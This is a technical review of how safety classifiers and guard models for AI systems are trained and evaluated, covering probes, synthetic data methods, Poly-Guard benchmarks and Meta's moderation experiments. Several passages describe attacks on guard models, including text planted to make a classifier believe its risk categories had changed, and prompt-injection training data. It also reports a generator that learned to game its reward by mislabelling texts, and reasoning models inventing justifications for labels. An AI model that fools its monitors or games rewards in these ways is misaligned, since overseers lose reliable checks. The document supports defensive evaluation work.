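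Probes that read the activation just before the reply caught more, but mostly because they detected the model's decision to refuse. When one model refused a prompt and another answered it, each model's score at this position tended to match its own decision. Training on more harm labels also made the linear probe worse here, which would be unexpected if it were measuring harm. The team had identified refusals by searching the replies for standard phrases, so some of the apparent gain came from refusals that the search had missed. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that the search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Such a probe can still serve as an early warning because it detects cases where the model nearly refused, but it offers little protection when the model is not close to refusing.

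The comparison is somewhat strict because it treats the probe as a replacement for refusals, when an operator would normally use both. The probes just before the reply flagged 15% to 20% of the harmful prompts that the search counted as answered.

Training on more labels gave the end-of-request probes two advantages. With 2,000 examples per class, the linear probe ranked persuasively framed requests better than the embedding classifier on all 15 models, by 0.11 in AUC. Probes with 500 or more examples per class also learned to ignore violent words in harmless requests. When the team set the threshold using only those harmless requests, the linear probe with 2,000 examples per class caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the model refused. The embedding classifier gained about three points from the same training examples. But at that threshold, the probe also flagged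 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models refused 4%.

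## Experiments that generate training data from a policy and a few examples

When an operator has a written rule but few examples of text that breaks it, a language model can write the training set. In April 2026, two researchers at the company Plurai trained small classifiers on 1,000 machine-written texts per rule, without human labels. The best open-weight classifier was about as accurate as the commercial model that wrote its training data, though measuring this took between 229 and 323 human-checked texts per rule. An earlier experiment at Apple showed that a generator can easily fill a training set with wrong labels.

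### Released guard models on specialised rules

Released guard models often miss violations outside the usual list of harms. *Poly-Guard* tested 19 of these models in eight domains, using more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents, such as platform guidelines, bar association guidance and the EU's data protection law (GDPR). The table gives F1 in percent for four open-weight models and the best score of any model.

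| Model | Messaging platforms | GDPR | Finance | Law | Education | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 33.5 | 39.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.7 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 66.4 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 69.4 | 55.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 63.8 |
| Best of 19 | 76.8 | 81.7 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 64.0 |

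About half the test texts break a rule, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 67%. No model reached 67% on code generation. Llama Guard 4 caught only 3.4% of the GDPR violations, although Llama Guard 2 caught 60.2%. But IBM's Granite Guardian did well enough on finance and education that operators in those fields might not need to train a classifier.

A separate test measured resistance to attack. It used violations that five of the stronger models had all caught, and added text meant to mislead a classifier, such as a false claim that the risk categories had changed. A program then refined the added text using a model's feedback. On average, WildGuard missed 19.8% of the altered violations and the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian missed 92.8%. Granite Guardian had the higher F1 on unaltered texts in more than half of the categories, so F1 on unaltered texts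 was a poor guide to robustness.

*Poly-Guard* labels texts according to the instructions given to the language models that produced them. It used one prompt to request texts that break a given rule and another to request the smallest change that would make each text harmless. A guard model would lose points for correctly judging a supposed violation that was too mild to break the rule, or a rewritten text that was still harmful.

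### From a policy to a training set

Generating data for a single rule usually involves five steps:

1. State the policy as a question with a yes-or-no answer, and supply a few texts that show the expected format and style.
2. Split the policy into dimensions, which are the ways that relevant texts can differ. For a rule against disclosing employees' GPS coordinates, one dimension is who or what the coordinates refer to.
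3. Have a language model write violating and compliant texts close to the boundary of the rule.
4. Check that each text has the intended label, and rewrite or discard those that fail.
5. Fine-tune a small model on the texts that pass.

The second step is included because a language model tends to return similar texts when it receives the same request 1,000 times. The third step removes the need to search real traffic for rare violations, because a generator can write enough of them for the training set. Anthropic trains its classifiers on texts generated from a written constitution, and other teams generate variants of jailbreaks they have observed.

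*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) started from a task description and 10 to 30 unlabelled examples, and used GPT-5-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, for all the writing and checking. GPT-5-mini proposed dimensions along which texts could vary, then listed possible values for each with estimated probabilities. This technique, called verbalized sampling, is meant to draw out less typical cases. For each training text, the program picked a dimension, a value and a label at random, and GPT-5-mini wrote a difficult case to match.

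Three more copies of GPT-5-mini then debated the label. One, the advocate, always defended the intended label. The other two were judges, one told to be strict and the other not to miss violations. They gave their verdicts separately, and if anyone disagreed, they read the others' arguments and answered again. The program accepted the text if both judges gave the intended label in either round. Otherwise, the generator received the objections and tried again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

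In one case, the generator had to write a compliant customer service conversation containing coordinates that didn't identify any employee. Its first attempt listed the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges called this a violation in both rounds, and the revised conversation gave the locations of service centres instead. Without the check, the classifier would have been trained on a violation labelled as compliant.

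### Results on four rules

Mazza and Levi tested the method on four rules. The first requires a customer service agent to send a set message when a user repeats a request three times, and the second forbids disclosing employees' coordinates. The third concerns whether an AI agent's research plan follows its instructions, and the fourth concerns whether a text contains health advice. They fine-tuned open-weight Qwen2.5 models with LoRA, and GPT-4.1-nano through a commercial service.

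The table gives accuracy in percent on the human-labelled test texts. The models that the team did not fine-tune received the rule in a prompt.

| Model | Repetition (158 texts) | Privacy (112) | Plans (164) | Health advice (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, not fine-tuned | 48 | 53 | 50 | 60 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89 | 77 | 87 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 82 | 80 | 85 |
| GPT-5-mini | 94 | 87 | 92 | 73 |
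| Qwen2.5 3B, fine-tuned | 92 | 80 | 87 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, fine-tuned | 93 | 85 | 92 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, fine-tuned | 96 | 87 | 93 | 89 |

Fine-tuning on the generated texts raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by 25 to 45 points. The 3-billion-parameter version matched or slightly beat the much larger gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. It trailed GPT-5-mini on three of the four rules and GPT-4.1 on two, so the table doesn't support Mazza and Levi's claim that their 3-billion-parameter models consistently match or outperform leading commercial models. Many of these gaps are within the margin of error, which is between 4 and 8 points for the small model.

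The health result is the most surprising, because all the fine-tuned models did better than GPT-5-mini, which had written and checked their training data. It may be easier to write a text that clearly gives advice than to decide whether an existing text does. GPT-5-mini may also have used a different definition of "health advice" from the people who labelled the test texts, since even GPT-4.1-nano scored 80% without fine-tuning.

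In the human-labelled test sets, the health texts and their labels come from an existing dataset. For the plan test set, a person created 82 violations by adding faults to 82 compliant plans. The compliant plans came from the same batch as the 30 unlabelled examples given to the generator, so this test may be easier than one with plans from another source.

The two customer service tests used dialogues from a public benchmark in *DynaGuard* (2025). The benchmark had only 34 suitable dialogues for one rule and 22 for the other, so Mazza and Levi added 124 human-annotated dialogues for the first rule and 90 for the second.

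They also generated between 114 and 124 test texts per rule by a similar procedure and had a person verify the labels. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 95% on these texts for both privacy and health advice, compared with 80% and 79% on the human-labelled sets. Since people checked the labels in both cases, the generated texts for these two rules were probably easier to classify. A builder who tested only on generated texts would have expected at most about a third as many errors as the model made on the human-labelled sets.

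All scores are accuracies on roughly balanced test sets, so precision would be much lower in traffic where violations are rare. Mazza and Levi don't report false alarm rates or choose a threshold for real traffic. They told the generator to include jailbreak attempts among its dimensions, but didn't test the classifiers against an attacker.

### The contribution of each part

Mazza and Levi measured the effect of checking labels by training one classifier on unchecked texts and another on texts that a single model had criticised and revised. On human-labelled test texts, the first was 58% accurate and the second 53%, compared with 85% for the full method. Mazza and Levi attribute the difference to wrong labels in the unchecked data.

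That drop is larger than expected from the paper's other figures. Both judges accepted the intended label from the start in nearly 70% of 1,350 debates about research plans. A classifier trained on data with that many good labels would normally exceed 58% accuracy, unless most of the wrong labels affected the same class. The paper doesn't name the task or the model in this comparison, so the drop is hard to investigate further.

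A simple alternative in which the two judges vote separately, without discussing the text, is also missing. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared debate with voting on questions with known answers and found that debate improved little on an initial majority vote. Debate also consistently increased the number of questions on which all the models agreed on a wrong answer. This is a particular concern for BARRED, which accepts a label only when its judges are unanimous.

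Theory offers some support for both sides. *Debate or Vote* (2025) treats each round as an update of the models' beliefs after seeing the others' answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) summarises the result as showing that debate among similar models leaves their expected accuracy unchanged. It also describes another theory, in which debate can beat voting if some of the answers are already strong evidence of the truth. Neither theory describes BARRED very well, because its advocate never changes position.

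The fixed advocate can also put pressure on a judge who is right. Once one judge agrees with the advocate, the other is outnumbered two to one. In a debate about vaccine ingredients, a judge who had found health advice in the text changed its verdict after noting that both other participants disagreed. That change was probably right, but *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that models often fail to correct a wrong answer when the majority supports it. BARRED's prompt tells judges not to change their answer automatically, which may help, and some judges did keep their verdicts through both rounds.

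Even unanimous judges provide less evidence than their number suggests if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two judges is wrong about 10% of texts, and their errors have correlation ρ. The chance that both are wrong about the same text is

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9,

which is 1% for independent judges and 6% when ρ is 0.56. That is the average correlation that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as they compared pairs of answers. They estimate the number of independent judges that would provide the same information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), or about 1.4 for those three models.

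BARRED's judges are copies of one model with different instructions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture. Hossain and colleagues compared pairs of different models with pairs made by giving the same open-weight model two different prompts. The same-model pairs shared slightly fewer errors on one dataset and considerably more on another. Adding a judge from another developer would be a simple precaution, but it would not guarantee that the judges' errors are independent.

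Requiring agreement can also remove the cases that most need a human decision. In one BARRED example, the generator had to describe a medical condition without giving advice. Its first attempt listed the symptoms of three kinds of eye infection, and a judge objected that such information could influence health decisions. The revised text mostly dropped the symptoms, so the classifier could no longer learn from it whether listing symptoms counts as advice. Nobody consulted the policy's owner, who may have a clear view on that question.

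Mazza and Levi tested the dimensions by varying how many values the generator could draw on, with five runs for each number. As the number grew, accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, and so did the share of test texts that a language model rated as relevant to at least one value. The team could probably have used a shorter list with little loss.

### Making generated violations look real

A classifier may learn to recognise machine writing if all the violations in its training set are machine-written and all the harmless texts come from real users. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) addressed this problem for two internal JPMorgan Chase services, a search engine for financial reports and a chatbot for cash management.

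Fence was inspired by generative adversarial networks, in which a generator and a discriminator train against each other. In Fence, only the generator's prompt changes, and the final classifier is not involved. The generator receives real, harmless queries and a description of the rule, and writes queries that violate it. A second language model, the discriminator, compares a real query with a generated one, guesses which is real and explains its guess. A third model uses these explanations to rewrite the generator's prompt so that the next violations are harder to tell from real queries.

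The team first tried to improve the discriminator's prompt as well. But every generated query was harmful and every real one was harmless, so the discriminator began to detect harm instead of signs of machine writing. The team then kept its prompt fixed.

They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model, with LoRA. For the search engine, the training set had 500 real harmless queries and 500 generated prompt injections (inputs meant to override the model's instructions). For the chatbot, it had 250 real queries and 250 generated off-topic ones. The test sets contained only real queries with human labels. The table gives macro-F1 and accuracy.

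| Classifier | Prompt injection (467 safe, 114 unsafe) | Off-topic queries (154 safe, 46 unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, not fine-tuned | 0.45, 80% | 0.44, 77% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.73, 78% | 0.45, 72% |
| Gemma 3 1B, data from one pass of the generator | 0.86, 92% | 0.45, 73% |
| Gemma 3 1B, data from the full method | 0.92, 95% | 0.66, 76% |

The untuned model scored the same as a classifier that passes every query. The fine-tuned model did much better on prompt injection, and most of the improvement came from generated data without the realism loop. The loop mattered more for off-topic queries, but the resulting classifier still made slightly more errors than one that passes everything. Its macro-F1 was higher because it caught some violations. Its recall is uncertain because the test had only 46 unsafe queries.

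These results are stronger evidence of performance in practice than scores on generated tests, because the queries came from actual users. But outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the data is private. Another language model also wrote the prompt for GPT-5.2, and a prompt written by a person might have improved its results. Besides a description of the rule, Fence needed someone to pick 250 or 500 harmless queries from the logs.

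### Rewarding the generator for difficult cases

Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple came closer to training a generator and classifier against each other in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025). They wanted to find texts that a small classifier with 300 million parameters would get wrong. They first trained the classifier on three public labelled datasets and measured its loss on each example. The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability.

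They discarded the 20% of examples with the highest loss as likely labelling errors, then used the remaining examples with above-average loss to fine-tune a generator with 7 billion parameters. The generator wrote 10,000 new texts, and the team trained the classifier further on those. In a second version, they trained the generator by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce outputs that earn a higher reward. The reward was the classifier's loss,

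reward = −log Pr(intended label | text),

so a text earned more when the classifier gave its intended label a lower probability.

The table shows F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts that people labelled.

| Training data for the classifier | F1 | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public datasets | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| With texts from the fine-tuned generator | 0.57 | 0.78 |
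| With texts from the reinforcement-trained generator | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| After another round of reinforcement learning | 0.47 | 0.69 |

Ordinary fine-tuning of the generator improved the classifier's ranking of texts but lowered its F1, which suggests that its threshold needed adjusting. Reinforcement learning gave no further improvement, and another round made both scores worse. The team read the generated texts and found that the generator had learned to write unsafe texts when asked for safe ones, and vice versa. One supposedly safe prompt asked how to manipulate people into believing that something was happening.

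The reward made this almost inevitable, because a classifier's loss is high both when a text is difficult and when its label is wrong. An independent label check like BARRED's could remove some of the mislabelled examples before training, but the generator would then be rewarded for producing mislabelled examples that the check misses.

Adding more generated text did not solve the problem either. In a different experiment by Ilin and colleagues, 100,000 generated examples raised the classifier's F1 on ToxicChat from 0.49 to 0.59, but a million raised it only to 0.55. Keeping only the generated texts that most resembled real labelled examples of the same class raised it to 0.77. The real examples were therefore valuable, even though the team used them only to select generated ones.

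### Who decides what counts as a violation

Mazza and Levi say that their method removes the need for extensive human annotation. This is true of the training set, where GPT-5-mini's judgement replaces an annotator's. How well that works depends on how closely the model's interpretation of the rule matches the rule owner's. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) warns that a model asked only for unsafe examples will follow its own safety training instead of the target policy. The model may also label harmless texts it produces as violations, and training on those makes a classifier block too much.

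Several teams have compared machine-made labels with human ones.

| Labels checked | Number checked | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard training dialogues | 743 | 92.6% |
| DynaGuard test dialogues | 25 | 96.0% |
| Policy violations by web agents | 287 | 89.8% |
| Hate speech, original HateBench texts | 7,838 | 86.4% |
| Hate speech, newer HateBench texts | 900 | 87.6% |

The third row comes from *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) and the last two from *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026). People also disagree with each other, so not every mismatch is a model error. But the mismatches lean in one direction. On the newer hate speech texts, the model labelled 58 texts hateful that people had labelled harmless, and the reverse happened only 19 times. A few wrong labels per hundred would matter less if they were random, because the correct ones would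 mostly outweigh them. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes similar biases in chat models such as GPT-3.5, which flag too much across many datasets and prompts. Generating more data with such a model would only reinforce its bias.

The test set needs human labels because if the same model labels both the training and the test data, a classifier that copies its mistakes will get a high score. *AdaGuard* (2026) reserves 20 categories for testing before it generates any policies. Holding out categories this way shows whether a classifier can handle unfamiliar rules, but it doesn't reveal errors that the labelling model makes on every rule.

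Human labels are useful before training as well. Before generating its full dataset, *DynaGuard* checked generated examples in rounds of 40, revising the instructions and removing ambiguous policies. It reached 90% agreement after four rounds, or 160 labels. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small trusted sample to estimate the judges' accuracy and find their shared errors.

An operator with 200 labelled examples could use them all to test a classifier trained on generated data. At an accuracy of about 85%, the margin of error would be 5 points either way. If the operator also used those examples to revise the policy or choose a threshold, the measured accuracy would probably be too high, and a fair test would need new labelled examples.

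## Results from a platform's own moderation data

Large platforms can test a classifier on their own posts, using labels from the people who write and enforce the rules. Meta has described two systems that learn a new rule from few labels. The first, announced in 2021, could work from a policy description with fewer than 50 examples, or with none. For the second, Meta researchers reported in December 2025 that reinforcement learning on a few hundred labels often matched supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands. They also claimed it could be up to 100 times as data-efficient, but the comparison behind that figure is incomplete.

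### Meta's few-shot system of 2021

Meta called its 2021 system Few-Shot Learner and said that it could begin enforcing a new rule within weeks instead of months. Meta's *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content* lists three ways to use it:

- give it a description of the policy and no examples;
- give it the description and fewer than 50 labelled examples;
- fine-tune it on a small number of examples.

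The system classifies posts by entailment, which means judging whether one text implies another. It adds a sentence such as "This is hate speech" to a post and estimates whether the post supports that sentence. An operator can apply a different rule by changing the sentence. In *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner*, the research paper behind the system, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned small language models this way with as few as eight examples. They reported an average improvement of 12% over earlier few-shot methods, measured on 18 standard language tasks rather than on Meta's moderation rules.

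The system also depended on many older labels. According to Meta's *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021), the company trained it first on billions of general language examples, then on violating and borderline posts that staff had labelled over the years, and finally on a short text explaining the new policy. This is another example of multi-distribution few-shot learning, and few other organisations have a comparable archive of labelled posts.

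Meta tested the system on posts that discourage COVID-19 vaccination with misleading claims and on posts that come close to inciting violence. It reported that harmful posts received a smaller share of views after the rollout than before, but gave no figures for either type of post. A live test is valuable because the people posting can react to the classifier. Meta also reported less hate speech, which it attributed to several changes, including some to the News Feed.

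### Learning from rewards

Liu and colleagues worked on three moderation tasks, identified only by number, from Meta's production data. Meta usually needs several months to get from a few hundred expert labels to a few thousand, so a method that needs only hundreds could be ready much earlier. They used sets of 661, 836 and 200 examples for reinforcement learning. Their main model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is open-weight and reads both text and images.

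The prompt contains the post, some information about the account and the policy as a series of steps. The model reasons through the steps in writing and then gives its decision in a fixed format. An ordinary label is of limited use for training this behaviour, because it gives the right decision but no reasoning to imitate. Reinforcement learning gets around this by having the model write its own reasoning. For each labelled example, the method, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), goes through four steps:

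1. Sample several answers from the model, each with its own reasoning.
2. Give each answer a reward R.
3. Compare each answer with the rest of its group by calculating its advantage, A = (R − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Adjust the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The simplest accuracy reward is 1 when the final decision matches the label and 0 when it doesn't. With this reward and one for using the right format, performance soon stopped improving. The accuracy reward also caused the model's explanations to shrink from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until they were little more than "true" or "false". This reward gives a careful explanation and an empty one the same score if they reach the same decision.

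Liu and colleagues therefore combined four equally weighted rewards, for accuracy, format, keeping the length within a target range, and the quality of the reasoning. Another language model or a human annotator checks the reasoning against a rubric. For a profile-matching task, for instance, one criterion is whether the model compared the two profile pictures correctly.

The table gives a made-up example of four answers about a post that violates the policy. Each total is the average of the four rewards.

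| Answer | Accuracy | Format | Length | Rubric | Total | Advantage, accuracy only | Advantage, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Violation", well reasoned | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.95 | +1 | +1.49 |
| "Violation", no reasoning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | +1 | −0.30 |
| "No violation", partly well reasoned | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.60 | −1 | +0.10 |
| "No violation", no reasoning | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 | −1.29 |

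The totals have a mean of 0.575 and a standard deviation of 0.251. If accuracy were the only reward, the first two answers would score the same. With all four rewards, training discourages the correct answer without reasoning and slightly encourages the wrong answer with some good reasoning. This is a drawback of equal weights, which make the decision count for only a quarter of the total.

On the first task, the added rewards still made decisions more accurate. The table gives F1 with the reported range of uncertainty.

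| Rewards | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| With length | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| With length and rubric | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The ranges overlap, but both models improved when the team added the rubric. Rewarding length alone did not improve Qwen3 8B. When people do the rubric checks, each training example needs several human judgements, so the number of examples understates the labelling work.

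The explanations remained unreliable. Models trained by reinforcement learning alone often failed to follow the instructions. Starting with supervised fine-tuning made the reasoning more orderly, but it also led to more plausible claims that neither the post nor the policy supported. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models were increasingly writing justifications for the expected label. Showing these explanations to users or appeals staff could mislead them about why the system made its decision.

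### A few hundred labels against tens of thousands

Qwen2.5-VL-7B often performed as well after reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples as after supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples typically raised recall at 90% precision by 5 to 15 percentage points. The improvement shrank when the supervised set reached tens of thousands, perhaps because the model's answers had become too fixed for it to explore different reasoning.

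However, the comparison may not isolate the effect of the training method. Liu and colleagues say their reinforcement learning examples were high-quality and sampled in the same way as the dataset that defines the correct standard. If the much larger supervised sets contained noisier labels or less representative posts, some of the advantage came from better data. Training with far fewer labelled examples is also possible without reinforcement learning. Mozes and colleagues' prompt-tuned PaLM roughly matched or beat BERT on three dialogue tasks with 80 labels, 300 times fewer than BERT's 24,000, though PaLM was a far larger model.

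Reinforcement learning needs fewer labels partly because it uses more computation. Performance improved sharply when training reached 2.4 billion tokens and levelled off at about 4.8 billion. At the speed the team measured on one task, 2.4 billion tokens would take about 145 hours on a single graphics card. By comparison, tuning Gemma on 800 examples took about 20 minutes in Google's tutorial.

The results also depend heavily on training settings. On the first task, changing the effective batch size (the number of samples the model processes before each update) had a very large effect on recall at 90% precision.

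| Effective batch size | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|
| 128 | 0.18 |
| 1,024 | 0.81 |
| 2,048 | 0.85 |
| 4,096 | 0.85 |

A team that tried only the smallest batch would probably conclude that the method doesn't work. The number of answers per example mattered too. On the first task, the performance score rose from 0.17 with 8 answers to 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128. On the second task, it rose only from 0.53 to 0.64 over the whole range. Choosing such settings and the threshold takes labelled validation examples, which the training counts of 661, 836 and 200 don't include.

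### What the model must already know

Reinforcement learning can work with so few labels because it mostly makes the model more consistent at something it can already do. Liu and colleagues tested this on the second task, starting from a model already trained with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct single answers from 72% to 82%. But the fine-tuned model was already fairly reliable when it answered each example 32 times. At least half of its answers were correct on 77% of the examples, and reinforcement learning raised this only to 83%.

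A more extreme result comes from mathematics, where *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that training on a single problem could improve a model as much as training on thousands, and concluded that the ability was already present in the base model. According to *Mirage or Method?* (2025), this works only when the model is already strong at the type of task. A general-purpose model may recognise harassment well but apply an unusual rule poorly, such as a tutoring service's ban on finished essays. An operator could check this before collecting many labels by sampling several answers from the model for each of a few dozen labelled examples. If the model almost never reaches the right decision, training will have few correct answers to reinforce.

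All the classifiers that Liu and colleagues report training are built on Qwen models, which calls for some caution. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a public set of maths problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test problems during its original training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

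Leaked test questions probably don't explain Meta's results, because the moderation data are private. But some of the improvement could come from the training process rather than the labels. Liu and colleagues could check by replacing the accuracy reward with a coin flip, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) does for arithmetic and code. A coin flip contains no information about the policy, so any improvement that remained wouldn't depend on the labels.

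### Sixty-one examples on which the model disagreed with itself

Some labelled examples teach the model nothing under an accuracy reward. If all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these silent groups. If the model is right with probability p, a group of N answers is silent with probability

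pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ.

When only correct decisions are rewarded, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all correct. If each answer has a 95% chance of being correct, this happens in 66% of groups of 8 but only 4% of groups of 64, which may help explain why larger groups worked better on Meta's first task. Adding length and rubric rewards reduces the number of groups that teach the model nothing, but when every decision in a group is correct, the model learns only about the quality of its writing.

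*DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system for language models, discards groups of answers that all receive the same reward during training and samples new ones. Such groups are particularly common in classification, where there are few possible answers. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) found that a method that kept only groups with mixed rewards and balanced the classes reached its best score three to five times faster than one without the filter. Without the balancing, training collapsed on a set of hospital records.

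Liu and colleagues applied a similar filter before training. They had Qwen3 8B classify each of the 677 examples six times, with different amounts of randomness. They called an example "easy" if all six decisions were correct, "hard" if all six were wrong, and a "disagreement" if the decisions differed. Then they trained the model on different subsets.

| Training examples | Number reported | Area under the precision-recall curve | F1 |
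|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only | 61 | 0.90 | 0.88 (0.86–0.89) |
| Easy only | 566 | 0.80 | 0.79 (0.77–0.81) |
| Both of these | 601 | 0.84 | 0.86 (0.84–0.87) |
| All, including hard | 677 | 0.85 | 0.87 (0.86–0.89) |

Training on the 61 disagreement examples worked at least as well as training on the full set. Adding them to the hundreds of easy examples raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.86.

An operator can also find disagreements without any labels, which helps if its budget is small. It could run the model six times on about 700 unlabelled posts and ask experts to label only the 60 or so on which the decisions differed. In ordinary traffic, where violations are rare, most of those posts might be harmless, so the operator would have to search for likely violations first. The team's examples came from a dataset that experts had already assembled.

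Liu and colleagues write that removing hard examples consistently improved performance, but in the table F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.86 and the area from 0.85 to 0.84. The subset sizes also don't add up correctly. The 76 hard examples, 61 disagreements and 566 easy examples make 703. The number of easy examples should probably be 540, the figure in the trade publication PPC Land's summary, which would make the total 677. This looks like a minor error and doesn't affect the result for the 61 disagreements.

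The claimed 100-fold advantage is a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning alone is about ten times as data-efficient as supervised fine-tuning. They say the advantage rises to 100 times because training on the 61 disagreement examples worked about as well as supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset, but they don't give the size of that dataset. If it was the 677 examples in the table, the ratio would be 11. A ratio of 100 would require about 6,100 examples. They may have multiplied the tenfold estimate by the elevenfold reduction from 677 examples to 61, but the first came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the second from Qwen3 8B.

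The scores are also hard to compare across experiments. Qwen3 8B had an F1 of 0.61 on the first task in the reward experiment, even with all four rewards, and 0.87 on the same task in the filtering experiment. The range of uncertainty was much narrower in the filtering experiment, which suggests a different test set. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but a different mix of posts could account for much of it, since F1 rises with the share of violations.

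A comparison with 61 randomly chosen examples would show how much the filter contributes. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025), a similar study of maths and puzzles, included such a comparison. Training on the 10% of problems that the untrained model got wrong most often raised accuracy on school maths problems by 34 to 39 points, while training on the easiest 10% raised it by 3 to 15 points. But a random 10% did almost as well as the hardest, falling only 1 to 5 points short.

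These results seem to contradict Meta's view that hard examples are harmful, but the studies define "hard" differently. Pikus and colleagues' hardest problems included many that a model sometimes solved during training, whereas Meta's hard examples were those the model got wrong six times out of six. Maths problems also have definite answers, but a moderation label may be wrong if a capable model always disagrees with it. For this reason, Ilin and colleagues at Apple discarded the examples that were hardest for their classifier. *BLM-Guard* (2026), a system for moderating video advertisements, instead collects examples that the model fails four times in a row.

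The wider evidence is mixed. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, 2026) reports gains of up to 12% in mathematics from balancing the difficulty of training problems, in less than half the usual number of training steps. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues) describes earlier findings on example difficulty as contradictory. A team with a few hundred moderation labels might benefit from having an expert recheck the examples its model always gets wrong, and correcting the labels or the policy before deciding whether to drop those examples.

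### Scores that are nearly always 0 or 1

Written reasoning pushes a classifier's scores close to 0 or 1, so a single score may not show how often the decision would change on repeated runs. A model can score an input near 1 even if it would reach the opposite conclusion in three out of ten runs.

Liu and colleagues tried two remedies, neither of which requires more labels. The first is to sample N pieces of reasoning, r₁ to r_N, for the same prompt q and average the scores:

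Pr(violation | q) ≈ (1/N) × Σ Pr(violation | rᵢ, q).

If three attempts give a score of 0.99 and a fourth gives 0.02, the average is 0.75, which represents the model's uncertainty better than any of the four scores. Most of the benefit came with the first four samples. But four scores near 0 or 1 can produce only about five clearly different averages, which is rather coarse for an operator who needs a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The model also has to write four explanations for every post.

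The second remedy is the two-decision format that raised recall at 90% precision from 0.05 to 0.59. The model makes a first decision, answers a few factual questions about the post, such as whether it contains a link, and then makes a final decision, whose probability becomes the score. The team reported this result for only one task and gave no range of uncertainty, but the improvement is large enough that the format is worth trying before paying for more labels.

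Apple researchers found the same problem on public data in *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on labelled safety data and tested it with and without written reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy at the default threshold, but at a false alarm rate of 1%, the model caught an average of 13.8% of the unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it. The problem also appeared without fine-tuning. In one example, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters initially gave a harmless text a 9% probability of being unsafe, which rose to 99% as it reasoned.

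Combining the scores from both modes kept most of each mode's benefits. Asking the model to state its confidence in words did not help, and on several datasets this method caught nothing at a 1% false alarm rate. An operator who looks only at a reasoning classifier's accuracy or F1 could therefore choose the wrong mode for a service where false alarms are a serious problem.

### Evasion in production data

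Meta's production data probably include posts by people trying to get around its earlier classifiers. But any such attacks are static, because those people wrote their posts before the new classifiers existed, and Liu and colleagues did not let anyone revise a post in response to the new classifiers' decisions. Their prompt includes text that the user controls, such as the username and biography, and they did not test whether instructions hidden there could change a decision. Outside researchers can apply the training method to the same open-weight models, but they can't repeat the experiments or attack the resulting classifiers, because the data and policies are private.

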